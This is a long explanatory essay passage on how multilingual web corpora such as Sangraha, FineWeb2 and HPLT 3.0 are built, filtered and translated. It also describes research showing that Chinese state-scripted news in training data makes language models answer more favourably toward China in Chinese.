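*IndicLLMSuite* (2024) describes the making of Sangraha, a training corpus for 22 Indian languages. Volunteers reviewed websites before the project copied them, and rejected gambling sites, adult sites and sites whose content was clearly machine-translated. But the project itself then machine-translated a large amount of English text from Wikipedia and its sister projects. This synthetic text makes up 162 billion of the corpus's 251 billion tokens.

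| Language | Tokens in Sangraha (billions) | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 34.5 | 28% |
| Odia | 12.5 | 90% |
| Sanskrit | 14.9 | 91% |
| Assamese | 12.0 | 97% |

Unlike with translated pages from a content farm, the team chose the English source, knew which program had translated it, and stored the result separately so that a user can leave it out. The team also had little choice, since the table shows that the Assamese part would have about 0.3 billion tokens without translation.

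Later projects are much larger. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by the chip maker NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat, presents 2.83 trillion tokens of translated text in the same 22 languages. For twelve of them, Google's Gemma 4 model translated each document and then scored its own translation from 0 to 100. It rewrote translations that scored under 75, and the team dropped any that still fell short. In Hindi, 93% of the released text had passed at the first attempt, compared with only 57% in Kannada. Self-scoring is a weakness because the model may miss errors it habitually makes. In tests with deliberate errors, it was worst at detecting omissions and leftover English.

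The team continued the training of a partly trained NVIDIA model with another 100 billion tokens, 45 billion of them in Indian languages, and varied the source of the Indian-language text. Natural text plus the new translations gave better results on knowledge and reasoning than existing public corpora. But three of the four tests behind this result are translations of English tests. About two-fifths of the training documents come from questions and answers that a language model had produced from English web pages, so the training text resembles the tests in origin and partly in form. A gain on the fourth test, MILU, which focuses on knowledge about India, would be better evidence that translation helps with what Indian users want to know.

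*MultiSynt/MT* (2026) extends the approach to 36 languages by translating about 155 million English web pages, drawn at random from those a quality classifier had rated highest. The quality filter should remove most low-quality pages, such as the boat-owner tips. But every language still receives the same pages, which reflect the concerns of people who write in English.

### English attitudes in other languages

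Translation normally preserves a text's stance. For example, a content farm might publish a Hindi translation of an English article called "Five ways to set boundaries with your parents". If enough such pages appear and few people write about the subject in Hindi, a model trained on these pages will tend to continue Hindi sentences about parents with advice on keeping them at a distance.

This may not have much effect, because most large models are trained mainly on English and carry over much of what they learn to other languages. The advice on parents could appear in a model's Hindi answers even if no Hindi page contained it. Sangraha's translations also come from encyclopedias and similar reference works, which contain fewer attitudes than advice articles do, though their choice of topics still reflects the people who wrote them. If translated text improves a model's Assamese, it may also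 help the model interpret Assamese authors more accurately, including those who disagree with the translated pages.

An experiment could separate these effects by further training three copies of one model, the first on pages by Hindi writers, the second on English pages translated into Hindi, and the third on the same English pages untranslated. If the second copy's answers in Hindi were closer to American survey results than the first copy's, the English content would have had an effect. If they were also closer than the third copy's, translation itself would have had an effect too. *MultiSynt/MT* links each translation to its source, which makes the last comparison fairly easy. None of the four tests in the Indian experiments measures values, so the gains on those tests don't show whether either effect exists.

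The closest existing evidence is a correlation. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) used the World Values Survey, which puts the same questions to representative samples of adults in many countries. They chose 94 questions and 21 country-language pairs. For example, they asked GPT-4o in Swahili to answer as a Kenyan citizen whether people have a duty towards society to have children. They counted an error if the model's answer differed from the national average by at least 50% of that average.

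The error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the fewest websites as for those with the most. The number of websites, on a logarithmic scale, statistically accounted for 44% of the variation in error rates, and for 72% with the older GPT-4 Turbo. Hindi and Swahili did not fit the pattern well, which Kazemi and colleagues attribute to the wide use of English in India and Kenya.

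Part of the pattern may come from defining an error as a percentage of the national average. On a scale of 1 to 10, an answer of 5 is acceptable if the average is 8, but an answer of 3 is an error if the average is 2. A country whose people tend to choose low numbers will therefore have a high error rate even if the model's misses are small. Kazemi and colleagues tried other thresholds, but these are also percentages of the average and have the same problem. They also left out Mandarin, which had a very high error rate although they class it as a well-resourced language. Including it would presumably have weakened the correlation.

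The number of websites also correlates with many other factors. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) points out that the languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented online. People in those countries differ from Americans and Germans in income, religion and political system, any of which could make their answers harder to predict from mostly English text. The four countries where GPT-4o did worst include Ethiopia and Tajikistan, where censorship may keep people from writing online what they would tell an interviewer.

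The study's measure also does not distinguish good websites from bad ones, so a farm that put a thousand translated sites online in Shona would make Shona look better resourced. The correlation suggests that models represent a society better when more text exists in its language, but it does not show whether machine-translated text helps or hurts. The study tests how well a model can imitate a citizen, and a model that knows little about Zimbabwe could do this badly regardless of what it would say when speaking for itself.

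The change between the two OpenAI models suggests that the amount of web text is only part of the explanation. OpenAI released them about six months apart, too short a time for the number of Hausa or Shona websites to change much. Yet the error rate for languages with few websites fell by about ten percentage points relative to the others, partly because GPT-4o did worse than its predecessor in some large languages, including English. Kazemi and colleagues suspect the cause was new training data and methods, either of which could have changed the answers even if the web stayed much the same.

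## FineWeb2 and the filtering of many languages at once

Most builders of multilingual corpora cannot read most of the languages they collect, so they may be unable to tell a Telugu news report from a list of search terms. Nobody has the staff to write separate filtering rules for a thousand languages. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that derives each language's rules from statistics on text in that language. The group, mostly from the AI company Hugging Face and the Swiss university EPFL, used it to turn 96 Common Crawl archives from 2013 to 2024 into a 20-terabyte corpus of 5 billion pages.

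### From a language label to a repeat count

The group first dropped addresses on a blocklist of adult sites and set aside the English pages, about 40% of the total. A language detector called GlotLID then labelled the rest and gave each label a confidence score between 0 and 1. A low score often means that the page is noisy or in a related language. Some earlier corpora used one cut-off for every language, such as 0.7 in mC4. FineWeb2 calculates a separate one for each:

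T = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − σ}}

The cut-off for each language is the median of its pages' scores minus their standard deviation, but it never goes below 0.3 or above 0.9. With a median of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, the program drops pages that score under 0.83.

To check the formula, the group trained models in nine languages on text selected with different cut-offs. The formula's cut-off was in the best range for seven of them. In Swahili it removed 64% of the pages and raised the model's score from 8.8 to 10.9, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. In Chinese it was 0.74 when the best cut-offs were around 0.9, but this made little difference because all the Chinese models scored between 14.4 and 15.1.

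Deduplication comes next. From each page's runs of five words, the program computes 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight. The chance that two pages share any one of these numbers equals their overlap, s. The program treats the pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group, which has a probability of

P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Two versions of the Luoyang repair page that differ in one word in fifty have an overlap of 0.82, so the program has a 96% chance of matching them. If they differ in one word in ten, the overlap is 0.33 and the chance falls to 0.2%. The program keeps one page from each cluster of duplicates and records the cluster's size.

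English assumptions do the most damage in the quality rules. One widely used English rule removes a page if its words average fewer than three characters. The Chinese sentence 洗衣机需要定期清洗 ("a washing machine needs regular cleaning") has four words that average 2.25 characters, so the rule would remove almost every Chinese page. A rule that most lines must end in punctuation fails in Thai, which normally does not mark the end of a sentence. Penedo and colleagues sorted their rules into three groups and could not use the English limits for two of them, because some rule would have removed either over 75% of the text or none of it in at least one language.

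FineWeb2 compares other ways of setting the limits by training 207 models. For word length, the best way was to match the share of text removed in English. If the English limit would remove 1% of the English Wikipedia, the Chinese limit is set to remove 1% of the Chinese Wikipedia, and might be 1.3 characters. For line endings and line length, the limit is the value that would remove 10% of the language's Wikipedia. The rules against repetition use averages from the crawl.

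A page therefore passes largely by looking like a Wikipedia article. The filtering removes keyword lists and menus but keeps the Luoyang page.

The last step, called rehydration, uses the number of duplicates recorded for each page to decide how many times to repeat it in training. In French, the quality rules had removed an above-average share of the pages with no duplicates and of those with a great many, and a smaller share of those in between. The group took a lower removal rate as a sign of higher quality. Pages with the duplicate count that had the lowest removal rate appear ten times, those with counts that had above-average rates appear once, and the rest fall in between.

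Rehydration could favour a content farm that copies its pages only a few times. If a farm put the same advice article on five sites, deduplication would keep one copy, but rehydration might then include that copy up to ten times, twice as often as it appeared before deduplication. A template page with 300 close copies would more likely appear only once.

### Gains on reading and knowledge tests

The group used nine languages for tuning, namely Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. They trained a separate model for each, with about 1.5 billion parameters, and tested it on reading comprehension, general knowledge, language understanding and common sense. They tried 197 tests and kept the 84 on which small models improved steadily and did better than chance. They then rescaled the results so that random guessing scores 0%. For example, a model that answers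 40% of four-option questions correctly scores (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%.

These are the average scores after each step for six of the languages:

| Language | Language detection | Deduplication | Quality rules | Rehydration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21.7 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 24.3 |
| French | 18.3 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 |
| Russian | 18.6 | 20.1 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
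| Thai | 11.1 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Turkish | 18.2 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 22.1 |

The quality rules and rehydration helped in every language, while deduplication alone did little in some. A fairer test is how the method does in languages that played no part in its design. The group chose five and compared FineWeb2 with two other multilingual corpora and with unfiltered text from Common Crawl:

| Language | FineWeb2 | HPLT 2.0 | CulturaX | Unfiltered |
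|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.4 | 13.9 |
| Indonesian | 20.3 | 22.4 | 20.5 | 17.9 |
| Italian | 18.6 | 17.8 | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| Japanese | 21.8 | 13.6 | 18.0 | 16.1 |
| Vietnamese | 21.1 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 17.1 |

FineWeb2 beat the unfiltered text in all five languages but came first in only three. Penedo and colleagues report that it beat earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of the full set of 14 languages. Some corpora that specialists had built for a single language did better than FineWeb2. In Japanese, the model trained on HPLT 2.0 did worse than the one trained on unfiltered text, which suggests a risk in using the same rules for every language. However, HPLT 2.0 also draws on other crawls, so its rules may not be the only cause.

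### Bibles, Wikipedias and mislabelled pages

FineWeb2 has separate files for 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 of the files contain at least 10,000 pages. In 70% of the files, more than half the pages come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. A model that learned one of these languages from its file alone would learn it mainly from scripture or encyclopedia articles, which could affect the model's attitudes far more than spam would.

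Other small files filled up with text in the wrong language. The detector labelled 2 terabytes of text as Dagbani, a language of Ghana with about a million native speakers, but most of it was English and German. A rule requiring at least two common words of the language on each page should have caught this. But the list of common Dagbani words came from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors had pasted in English articles to translate later, so it included English words. With a cleaned list, the rule removed over 99% of the pages.

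Such errors are hard to avoid when a language is rare online. The share of correctly labelled pages, or precision, is

precision = x·r / (x·r + (1 − x)·f)

Here x is the language's true share of the web, r is the share of its pages that the detector finds, and f is the share of other pages that it wrongly labels as that language. If one page in 100,000 is in the language, and the detector finds 95% of these and mislabels only one in 1,000 of the others, precision is below 1%.

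For languages with this problem, the group kept only pages with at least one word typical of the language and rare in others. Native speakers checked the results in three languages. Precision rose from 69% to 95% in Bavarian and from 2% to 27% in Gilaki, a language of Iran, but only from 1.8% to 4.1% in Moroccan Arabic. The Moroccan file has about 2.4 million pages, so if the check was representative, only about 100,000 are in Moroccan Arabic. Most of the rest are presumably in standard Arabic or another variety.

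### HPLT 3.0 and its human readers

*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) presents an even larger corpus, with 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 combinations of language and script. The corpus comes from a European research project and draws on the Internet Archive as well as Common Crawl. A program scores each page on features such as length, odd characters and whether the page stays in one language. The released corpus groups the pages by score into levels from 5 to 10, and users can choose which levels to train on.

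The project also had people read random samples in 23 languages. They marked text as "unnatural" if it was a word list for search engines, very obvious machine translation or mostly boilerplate. The results are one of the few direct estimates of content farm text in a finished corpus. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of unnatural pages were 2–8% in Chinese, 5–10% in Spanish, 13–23% in Japanese and 24–30% in Czech. Pornography was mostly under 2%.

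These figures depend heavily on the reader. One Czech reader called 34% of the pages unnatural, while another called 1% unnatural. Readers also miss fluent filler because, like the Chinese classifiers, they are given only one page at a time.

Counts of frequent phrases give a rough measure of how much spam the scoring let through. The Spanish word for "prostitutes" occurs 549 million times in the corpus, about once in every 1,200 Spanish tokens. "Mostbet", a betting brand, occurs 20 million times in the Azerbaijani text. Such counts exaggerate the number of spam pages, as does the figure from the audit of Chinese corpora, which classed 4.95% of the long tokens in an HPLT release as polluted.

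To compare corpora, the project trained models with about 2 billion parameters in seven languages. Models trained on the older and smaller MADLAD-400 did best, followed by those trained on HPLT 3.0, with FineWeb and HPLT 2.0 roughly tied for third. So a newer, larger corpus with a more elaborate pipeline isn't necessarily better. The result doesn't directly contradict the FineWeb2 results, because French is the only language that both comparisons tested. Oepen and colleagues say the result needs follow-up studies.

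They also trained Spanish models on pages from different score levels. The lowest-scoring pages gave clearly worse results than a random sample, but the highest-scoring pages gave no clear improvement over it. The group suspects that the highest-scoring pages were too alike. It therefore seems safer to remove the lowest-scoring pages than to keep only the highest-scoring ones.

### Carrying a standard of quality across languages

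Newer filters use trained classifiers to judge a page's content as well as its form. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) introduces FineWeb2-HQ, a selection from FineWeb2 in 20 languages, and defines high-quality text as structured and rich in knowledge. According to *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), models trained on 15% of FineWeb2's tokens, selected this way, matched models trained on the full dataset.

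The definition of quality may partly explain that success. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) objects that the classifiers' examples of good text include exam questions from the MMLU and INCLUDE collections. A filter trained on them may select text that helps with exams in particular, and researchers then judge the filter largely by exam results.

*Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) presents JQL, which uses language models to judge the quality of text, defined as its educational value. In tests on 35 languages, JQL clearly outperformed rules based on the form of the text, and it also worked in languages that were not in its training data.

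Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, extended the idea to over 100 languages. They had a language model translate about 5 million pages into English and scored the translations with existing English classifiers. They then trained a small network to predict each score from a numerical summary of the original page, so the finished filter needs no translation. They tried two standards used to filter English corpora: educational value, from FineWeb-Edu, and resemblance to answers to instructions, from DCLM.

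Models trained on the top 10% of pages by either standard averaged about 41% on nine tests, so the choice of standard made little difference to the scores. Even text in other languages picked by a network trained only on English pages gave clearly better results than unfiltered FineWeb2. The two standards may still keep different pages, however, and two models with the same test scores could have learned quite different outlooks.

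A classifier of this kind applies an English standard of good writing to every language. The group translated pages from other languages into English, not the reverse, so the filter at least learned from local subjects. They also found no loss on tests of regional and cultural knowledge. But a model can do well on such tests, for example by knowing how Indonesians celebrate a wedding, and still give advice that assumes an American family.

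None of these standards specifically excludes content farms. A tidy article on home remedies is structured, seems educational and reads like an answer to a question. The same is true of many of the sample essays that pass the Chinese classifiers.

### Japanese rules and Japanese advice sites

Such articles caused a scandal in Japan in 2016. The internet company DeNA ran a health site called WELQ, for which low-paid freelancers wrote long articles, often by rewording other sites, to rank high in search results. One article suggested that a ghost might cause stiff shoulders. DeNA closed the site that November after public criticism, and soon took down its similar sites.

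Researchers at the Tokyo Institute of Technology later built the Swallow corpus, with rules designed for Japanese. They started from 21 Common Crawl archives from 2020 to 2023 and kept about 173 million pages, with 312 billion characters. One rule requires that at least 20% of a page's characters be hiragana, the script that Japanese uses for particles and verb endings. A list of product names contains little hiragana, so the rule detects text without grammar more directly than a count of word lengths could. Other rules drop pages with fewer than 400 characters, pages whose average sentence is under 20 or over 90 characters, and whole sites with too many forbidden expressions.

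The researchers continued pretraining five existing models on the corpus, which raised their scores on Japanese tests by 6.6 to 8.1 points. Much of that gain could come simply from training on more Japanese text. One of the models, Llama 2 13B, gained more from Swallow than from other Japanese corpora, which is better evidence for the rules.

WELQ had closed before the first of these crawls, but its articles would easily have passed the filters because they were long and had normal sentences and plenty of hiragana. The group later added a classifier for educational value, which might well have given an article about stiff shoulders a high score. Knowing Japanese helped the builders recognise text that is not proper Japanese, but to recognise bad medical advice they would have needed to know about medicine or the publisher.

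### Gambling pages on Indonesian government sites

Judging a page by its publisher can mislead when the publisher's site has been hacked. In Indonesia, where gambling is illegal, people who promote online casinos break into the websites of ministries, local governments and universities and plant pages there. Addresses that end in .go.id (government) or .ac.id (universities) rank well in search results, and the authorities can't simply block them.

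A filter that treats these addresses as reliable would keep the planted pages. A blocklist of gambling sites would miss them, and so would a volunteer who approved the university's site after looking at its home page. Oepen and colleagues found "slot online" 33 million times and "judi online" ("online gambling") 24 million times in the Indonesian part of HPLT 3.0. They don't say how many of these phrases were on hacked sites.

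One FineWeb2 rule could fail in the same way. For some small languages, it restores a page that lacks the language's typical words if the web address suggests a place where the language is spoken. For Nigerian Pidgin, the clues include ".ng" and "nigeria". If somebody planted an English casino page on a Nigerian university's site and the language detector misidentified it as Pidgin, the rule would restore it. A safer filter would assess each page separately, or look for pages that are unrelated to the rest of their site.

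### People and speech that filters discard

Filters also remove text that is not spam. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, presented at the AI conference AAAI, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) measured how many mentions of people filters remove from English web data. They took five samples of about 103,000 pages each from an August 2024 crawl, matched the names to entries in the database Wikidata, and sorted the people by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. They then applied five filters against harmful text and two quality classifiers. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each removed.

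| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list of obscene words | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase list of hateful words | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
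| Quality: resembles Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality: resembles pages shared on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Each harm filter affected one of the two groups of women most. This is partly because the filters worked as intended, since the Western women they removed most often were pornographic actors. The effect on the whole sample was also small. In the study, women received 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the strictest harm filter. The Reddit-based quality classifier raised their share to 24.7%, a much larger change.

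The quality classifiers were poor at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85% of all sentences but 90.5% of those that the harm filters had flagged. The Reddit-based classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the flagged ones. Flagged sentences therefore made up a larger share of the text after quality filtering than before.

The study covers only English pages and people with an entry in Wikidata, so it can't show what happens to ordinary speakers of other languages, but the steps in FineWeb2 suggest some of it. If a woman in Casablanca writes a forum post about her divorce, in Moroccan Arabic with some French, the language detector may be unsure of the label, the post may have fewer than the required 50 words, and an educational classifier would probably rate it low. A law firm's page on divorce in standard Arabic would pass every step. A model trained on what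 remains could explain the law well but would have little training data on how people in her position feel, which might change the sympathies it expresses.

No one has tested whether this happens. Penedo and colleagues state that their tests do not measure bias or diversity. The HPLT project's 127 candidate tests include some on truthfulness and recognising toxic text, and Sabolčec and colleagues tested cultural knowledge, but none of these teams tested what stances a model takes. Stranisci and Hardmeier leave the effect of filters on models' language to future work. They also surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones contain little information about filtering, so outsiders often can't tell which filters developers applied to a commercial model's training text.

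The effect of FineWeb2's filtering on a model's stances would be fairly simple to test, because the group also published the text from before it applied the quality rules. Researchers could train one model on the filtered pages and another on an equal amount of the earlier text, then ask both the same stance questions. They would need larger models than the ones in these studies, which do only moderately better than guessing on many tests and may be too weak to answer consistently.

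## State-scripted news copied across the Chinese web

None of the filters described so far would remove a government press release, and a spam audit would class its slogans as normal. Such text is common on the Chinese web, partly because the Communist Party's Publicity Department, which supervises the news media, gives newspapers scripts to print. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues use the term "state-coordinated media" for news that a government scripts or selects. Their six studies trace this text from a public training corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots.

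### Matching web pages to scripted articles

The group compared two collections of state-coordinated text with the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, the cleaned combination of mC4 and OSCAR. One collection has 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that several of the same researchers had earlier traced to government scripts. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the official doctrine of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

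Like deduplication, the comparison uses runs of five words, but with a different formula, called cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are how many times run i occurs in each of the two documents. If no run occurs twice in either document, the formula divides the number of shared runs by the square root of the product of the two documents' run totals. A result of 0.2 or more counts as a match. If an article and a web page have 500 runs each, they need to share 100 to match, which one copied passage of 104 words would provide. If the page has 2,000 runs because it also contains advertisements and other stories, they need to share 200.

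This standard is much looser than the one for deduplication. An article spliced in equal parts from five sources of its own length has a similarity of 0.2 with each, just enough to count as a match, but deduplication would keep it. Two research assistants checked pairs with similarities between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did. Some of the weakest matches are therefore probably coincidences.

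In total, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Pages about football or the weather matched at about that average rate, while pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched at rates from 3.28% to 23.98%. The highest rate was for plenums, the full meetings of the Party's Central Committee. A page counted as being about a plenum only if it contained the official terms for the Party, the committee and the meeting, so the search favoured pages in official language and would have missed posts that referred to the meeting only informally.

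The group also counted some other kinds of page for comparison:

| Documents counted | Share of Chinese CulturaX |
|---|---|
| On government or court websites | 1.65% |
| Text matches state-coordinated media | 1.64% |
| Text matches a Chinese Wikipedia article | 0.13% |
| On Chinese Wikipedia's own site | 0.04% |

The first two figures are almost equal by coincidence, since most of the matching pages are not on government sites. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers on the political science website Good Authority, reports that state-produced news is 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio compares copies of state text on any site with Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site only. When the researchers looked for copied text in both cases, the ratio was about 12, which is a fairer figure and still very large.

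*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data*, a page on the study's companion website, reports that the match rate was highest in the documents from mC4, at 2.1%. Spam phrases make up an estimated 2–3% of mC4's Chinese text. Copied state news may therefore be about as common there as spam, though the two figures measure different things. Cleaning can remove most of the spam, but the usual filters don't target the news.

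The 1.64% also leaves out much government-influenced text. The two collections don't include most of the output of Xinhua, the state news agency. When the group compared a sample of CulturaX with 7.2 million Xinhua articles and transcripts of the main evening television news, it found consistently higher match rates.

### Where the matching pages are

Only 12.2% of the matching documents were on a government site or one of 3,383 known Chinese news sites, compared with 7.64% of all documents in Chinese CulturaX. These figures are probably too low because the list of sites is incomplete, but most of the copies are evidently on other sites. Blocking every known government and news site would remove only about an eighth of the copies.

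The copies are also spread very thinly across domains. The ten domains with the most matches contain 21,393 of them, or 0.7% of the total. Most of the ten are predictable, such as Xinhua and the central government's site, but the other three are a biotechnology company's site (1,892 matching pages), a site for reading fiction (1,598), and a machine manufacturer's site (1,571).

A machine manufacturer has little reason to publish 1,571 pages of political news. Somebody may have filled the site with copied articles to attract search traffic, perhaps after taking over an old domain or hacking an active one. State news suits a content farm because it is free, plentiful and unlikely to get the owner into trouble. But Waight and colleagues did not investigate these sites, and three domains out of many thousands are too few to show how much of the copying content farms do.

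Many other kinds of sites may host scripted text. A university may post a Party circular, a company may report on its staff's study session, and a sample-essay site may offer model reflections on a plenum that quote the official communiqué at length. When the research assistants compared the subjects of matched documents, they most often found no central focus, usually because the web page combined several unrelated items. Both content farms and ordinary news portals publish such pages.

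Waight and colleagues think that fewer of the 3.1 million matching pages come from reprints of scripted articles than from standard official phrases, which have spread across the Chinese internet and which people use without being told to. *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say by shaping the web they learn from*, a news release from UC San Diego, where two of the researchers work, also emphasises recirculation through reposts and ordinary pages. Nobody has sorted the other 88% of the matching pages by type of site, so the share on content farms could be tiny or very large.

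The official sites themselves are almost all in Common Crawl. Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship, has published a machine-written summary of *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025). According to this summary, researchers searched Common Crawl for 326 Chinese government and state media domains and found content from 325. This count doesn't measure how much text comes from these sites, because a domain with one page counts as much as a domain with a million.

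### Completing a phrase from memory

The group then looked for traces of such text in commercial models. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from the rest of CulturaX, and 1,000 typical of the rest. They gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real one. They divided the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other by the length of the longer, and counted a result below 0.4 as memorised.

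The five models, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, rates at least as high as those for the ordinary phrases. Many of the ordinary phrases were website boilerplate, such as the notice on the news portal Sina that it does not necessarily endorse the views in an article. The models evidently learn whatever text is repeated across the web, including legal notices and slogans.

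Waight and colleagues tested whether official Chinese is so formulaic that a model could guess the second half of a slogan without having seen it. They counted the different ways each phrase's opening continues in a sample of CulturaX, and found only one continuation for 44% of the ordinary phrases and 6.5% of the state phrases. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, but the models completed them at least as often as the ordinary ones.

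The group also tested the models on random three-sentence passages from 6,499 scripted articles, each printed in at least 30 newspapers on the same day. The five models together completed 50 passages. Claude 3 Opus completed 26 of these, or 0.4% of the passages it could have completed. Some of the 50 are weak evidence. In a report on a rocket launch, for example, the second half largely repeats the first, so the model could copy from the prompt. A report on an interest rate cut in May 2015 is stronger evidence. Three models continued it in nearly the original words and gave the correct new rates, 5.1% for loans and 2.25% for deposits, which were not in the prompt.

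These results make it very likely that the companies trained their models on state-coordinated text. The results don't show which sites the text came from, because the models would complete a phrase equally well whether they had learned it from Xinhua or the machine manufacturer. According to *Memorization Evidence*, also on the companion website, newer and larger models complete more of the phrases.

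### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the group used continued pretraining on Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. Meta had trained it on very little Chinese, so it had probably seen almost no Chinese state news before. The researchers trained separate copies on three sets of Chinese documents:

- Scripted news, which newspapers had printed from a government script.
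- Unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length.
- Ordinary web pages from CulturaX, matched by length only, after removing any page with a similarity above 0.1 to the state-coordinated text.

The researchers trained each copy on up to 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens and saved a version after every 6,400 examples. Each set had only 41,517 documents, so some examples must be repeats or different pieces of the same article. To save computation, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

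The group then gave every version, including a base version without the extra Chinese text, the same short post-training on 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English. It asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China, such as "Is Xi Jinping a good leader?" and "Are Chinese courts corrupt?" OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the base version's and chose the one more favourable to China.

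After 6,400 scripted examples, the trained version won almost 80% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. With 144 questions, chance could move this figure by six or seven points, so the effect is far too large to be due to chance. The examples totaled at most 3.3 million tokens, a small amount for pretraining.

The two comparison sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so than scripted news. More Chinese text of any kind therefore moved the model in the same direction, and scripting added something on top. Two of the group's examples, from the base version and the three versions with 64,000 examples, give an idea of the differences:

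| Extra training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are local elections in China fair? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |
| Unscripted news | No, its system is a hybrid | Yes, but many of the rules are unfair |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, under the Communist Party | Yes, under a multi-party system |

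The last answer on elections is wrong about the party system, so a favourable answer may come from confusion as well as slant. When GPT-4o judged each answer on its own instead of comparing it with the base version's, scripted news still had the largest effect.

The effect carried over to other languages. When the group asked the versions trained on scripted news the same questions in different languages, answers shifted most in Chinese, including traditional characters, followed by Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. English answers also shifted, but less. Waight and colleagues attribute this order to shared tokens, since Japanese uses many Chinese characters and Korean uses few. Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China.

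The group also repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, which is newer and smaller than Llama 2 13B, and reached the same conclusions. When they translated the post-training instructions into Chinese, all three sets of documents had less effect. The translation didn't change the instructions' content, so even post-training unrelated to politics can weaken a slant from pretraining if it is in the same language as the slanted documents. Commercial chatbots sold in countries near China presumably get far more Chinese post-training than this.

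### The same question in two languages

Because the training had its largest effect in Chinese, Waight and colleagues predicted that commercial models would also be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages and translated the answers into one language so that raters could not easily tell which was which. Nine research assistants chose the answer that reflected better on the subject of the question. They chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for 70 questions about China and 52.8% of the time for 191 questions about other subjects.

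The second figure is close to chance because it averages questions with opposite results. Most raters preferred the answer from the Chinese prompt on some questions and the answer from the English prompt on others. A later test that used a language model as the judge partly explained this split. It found that answers about Russia and North Korea were also often more favourable in Chinese, while answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

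The same test covered four commercial models. These are the shares of comparisons about China in which the judge found the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable:

| Model | Judge | Chinese answer more favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

In each family, the larger model had the larger gap. Two of the models judged their own answers, but both answers in a pair came from the same model, which makes this less of a problem. Correcting the results with a sample of human labels changed them little.

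People do ask chatbots about such subjects, but not very often. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, the group estimated that 1.7% of Chinese conversations began with a question or task about Chinese politics. They examined 98 of these. In 46, the user wanted ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a work document, and in 29, information or an opinion. The group then gave the models 822 WildChat prompts and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

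Official phrases could spread further through essays like these. If a student publishes an essay that ChatGPT wrote in official language, a crawler may later collect it as ordinary web text. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

A gap between languages is debatable evidence of a value. The tendency recurs over hundreds of questions, as a value should, but it weakens or disappears when the user switches to English. The model may have learned two ways of talking about China and use one or the other depending on the language. Either way, a user who writes only in Chinese gets the same answers.

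### Thirty-seven countries

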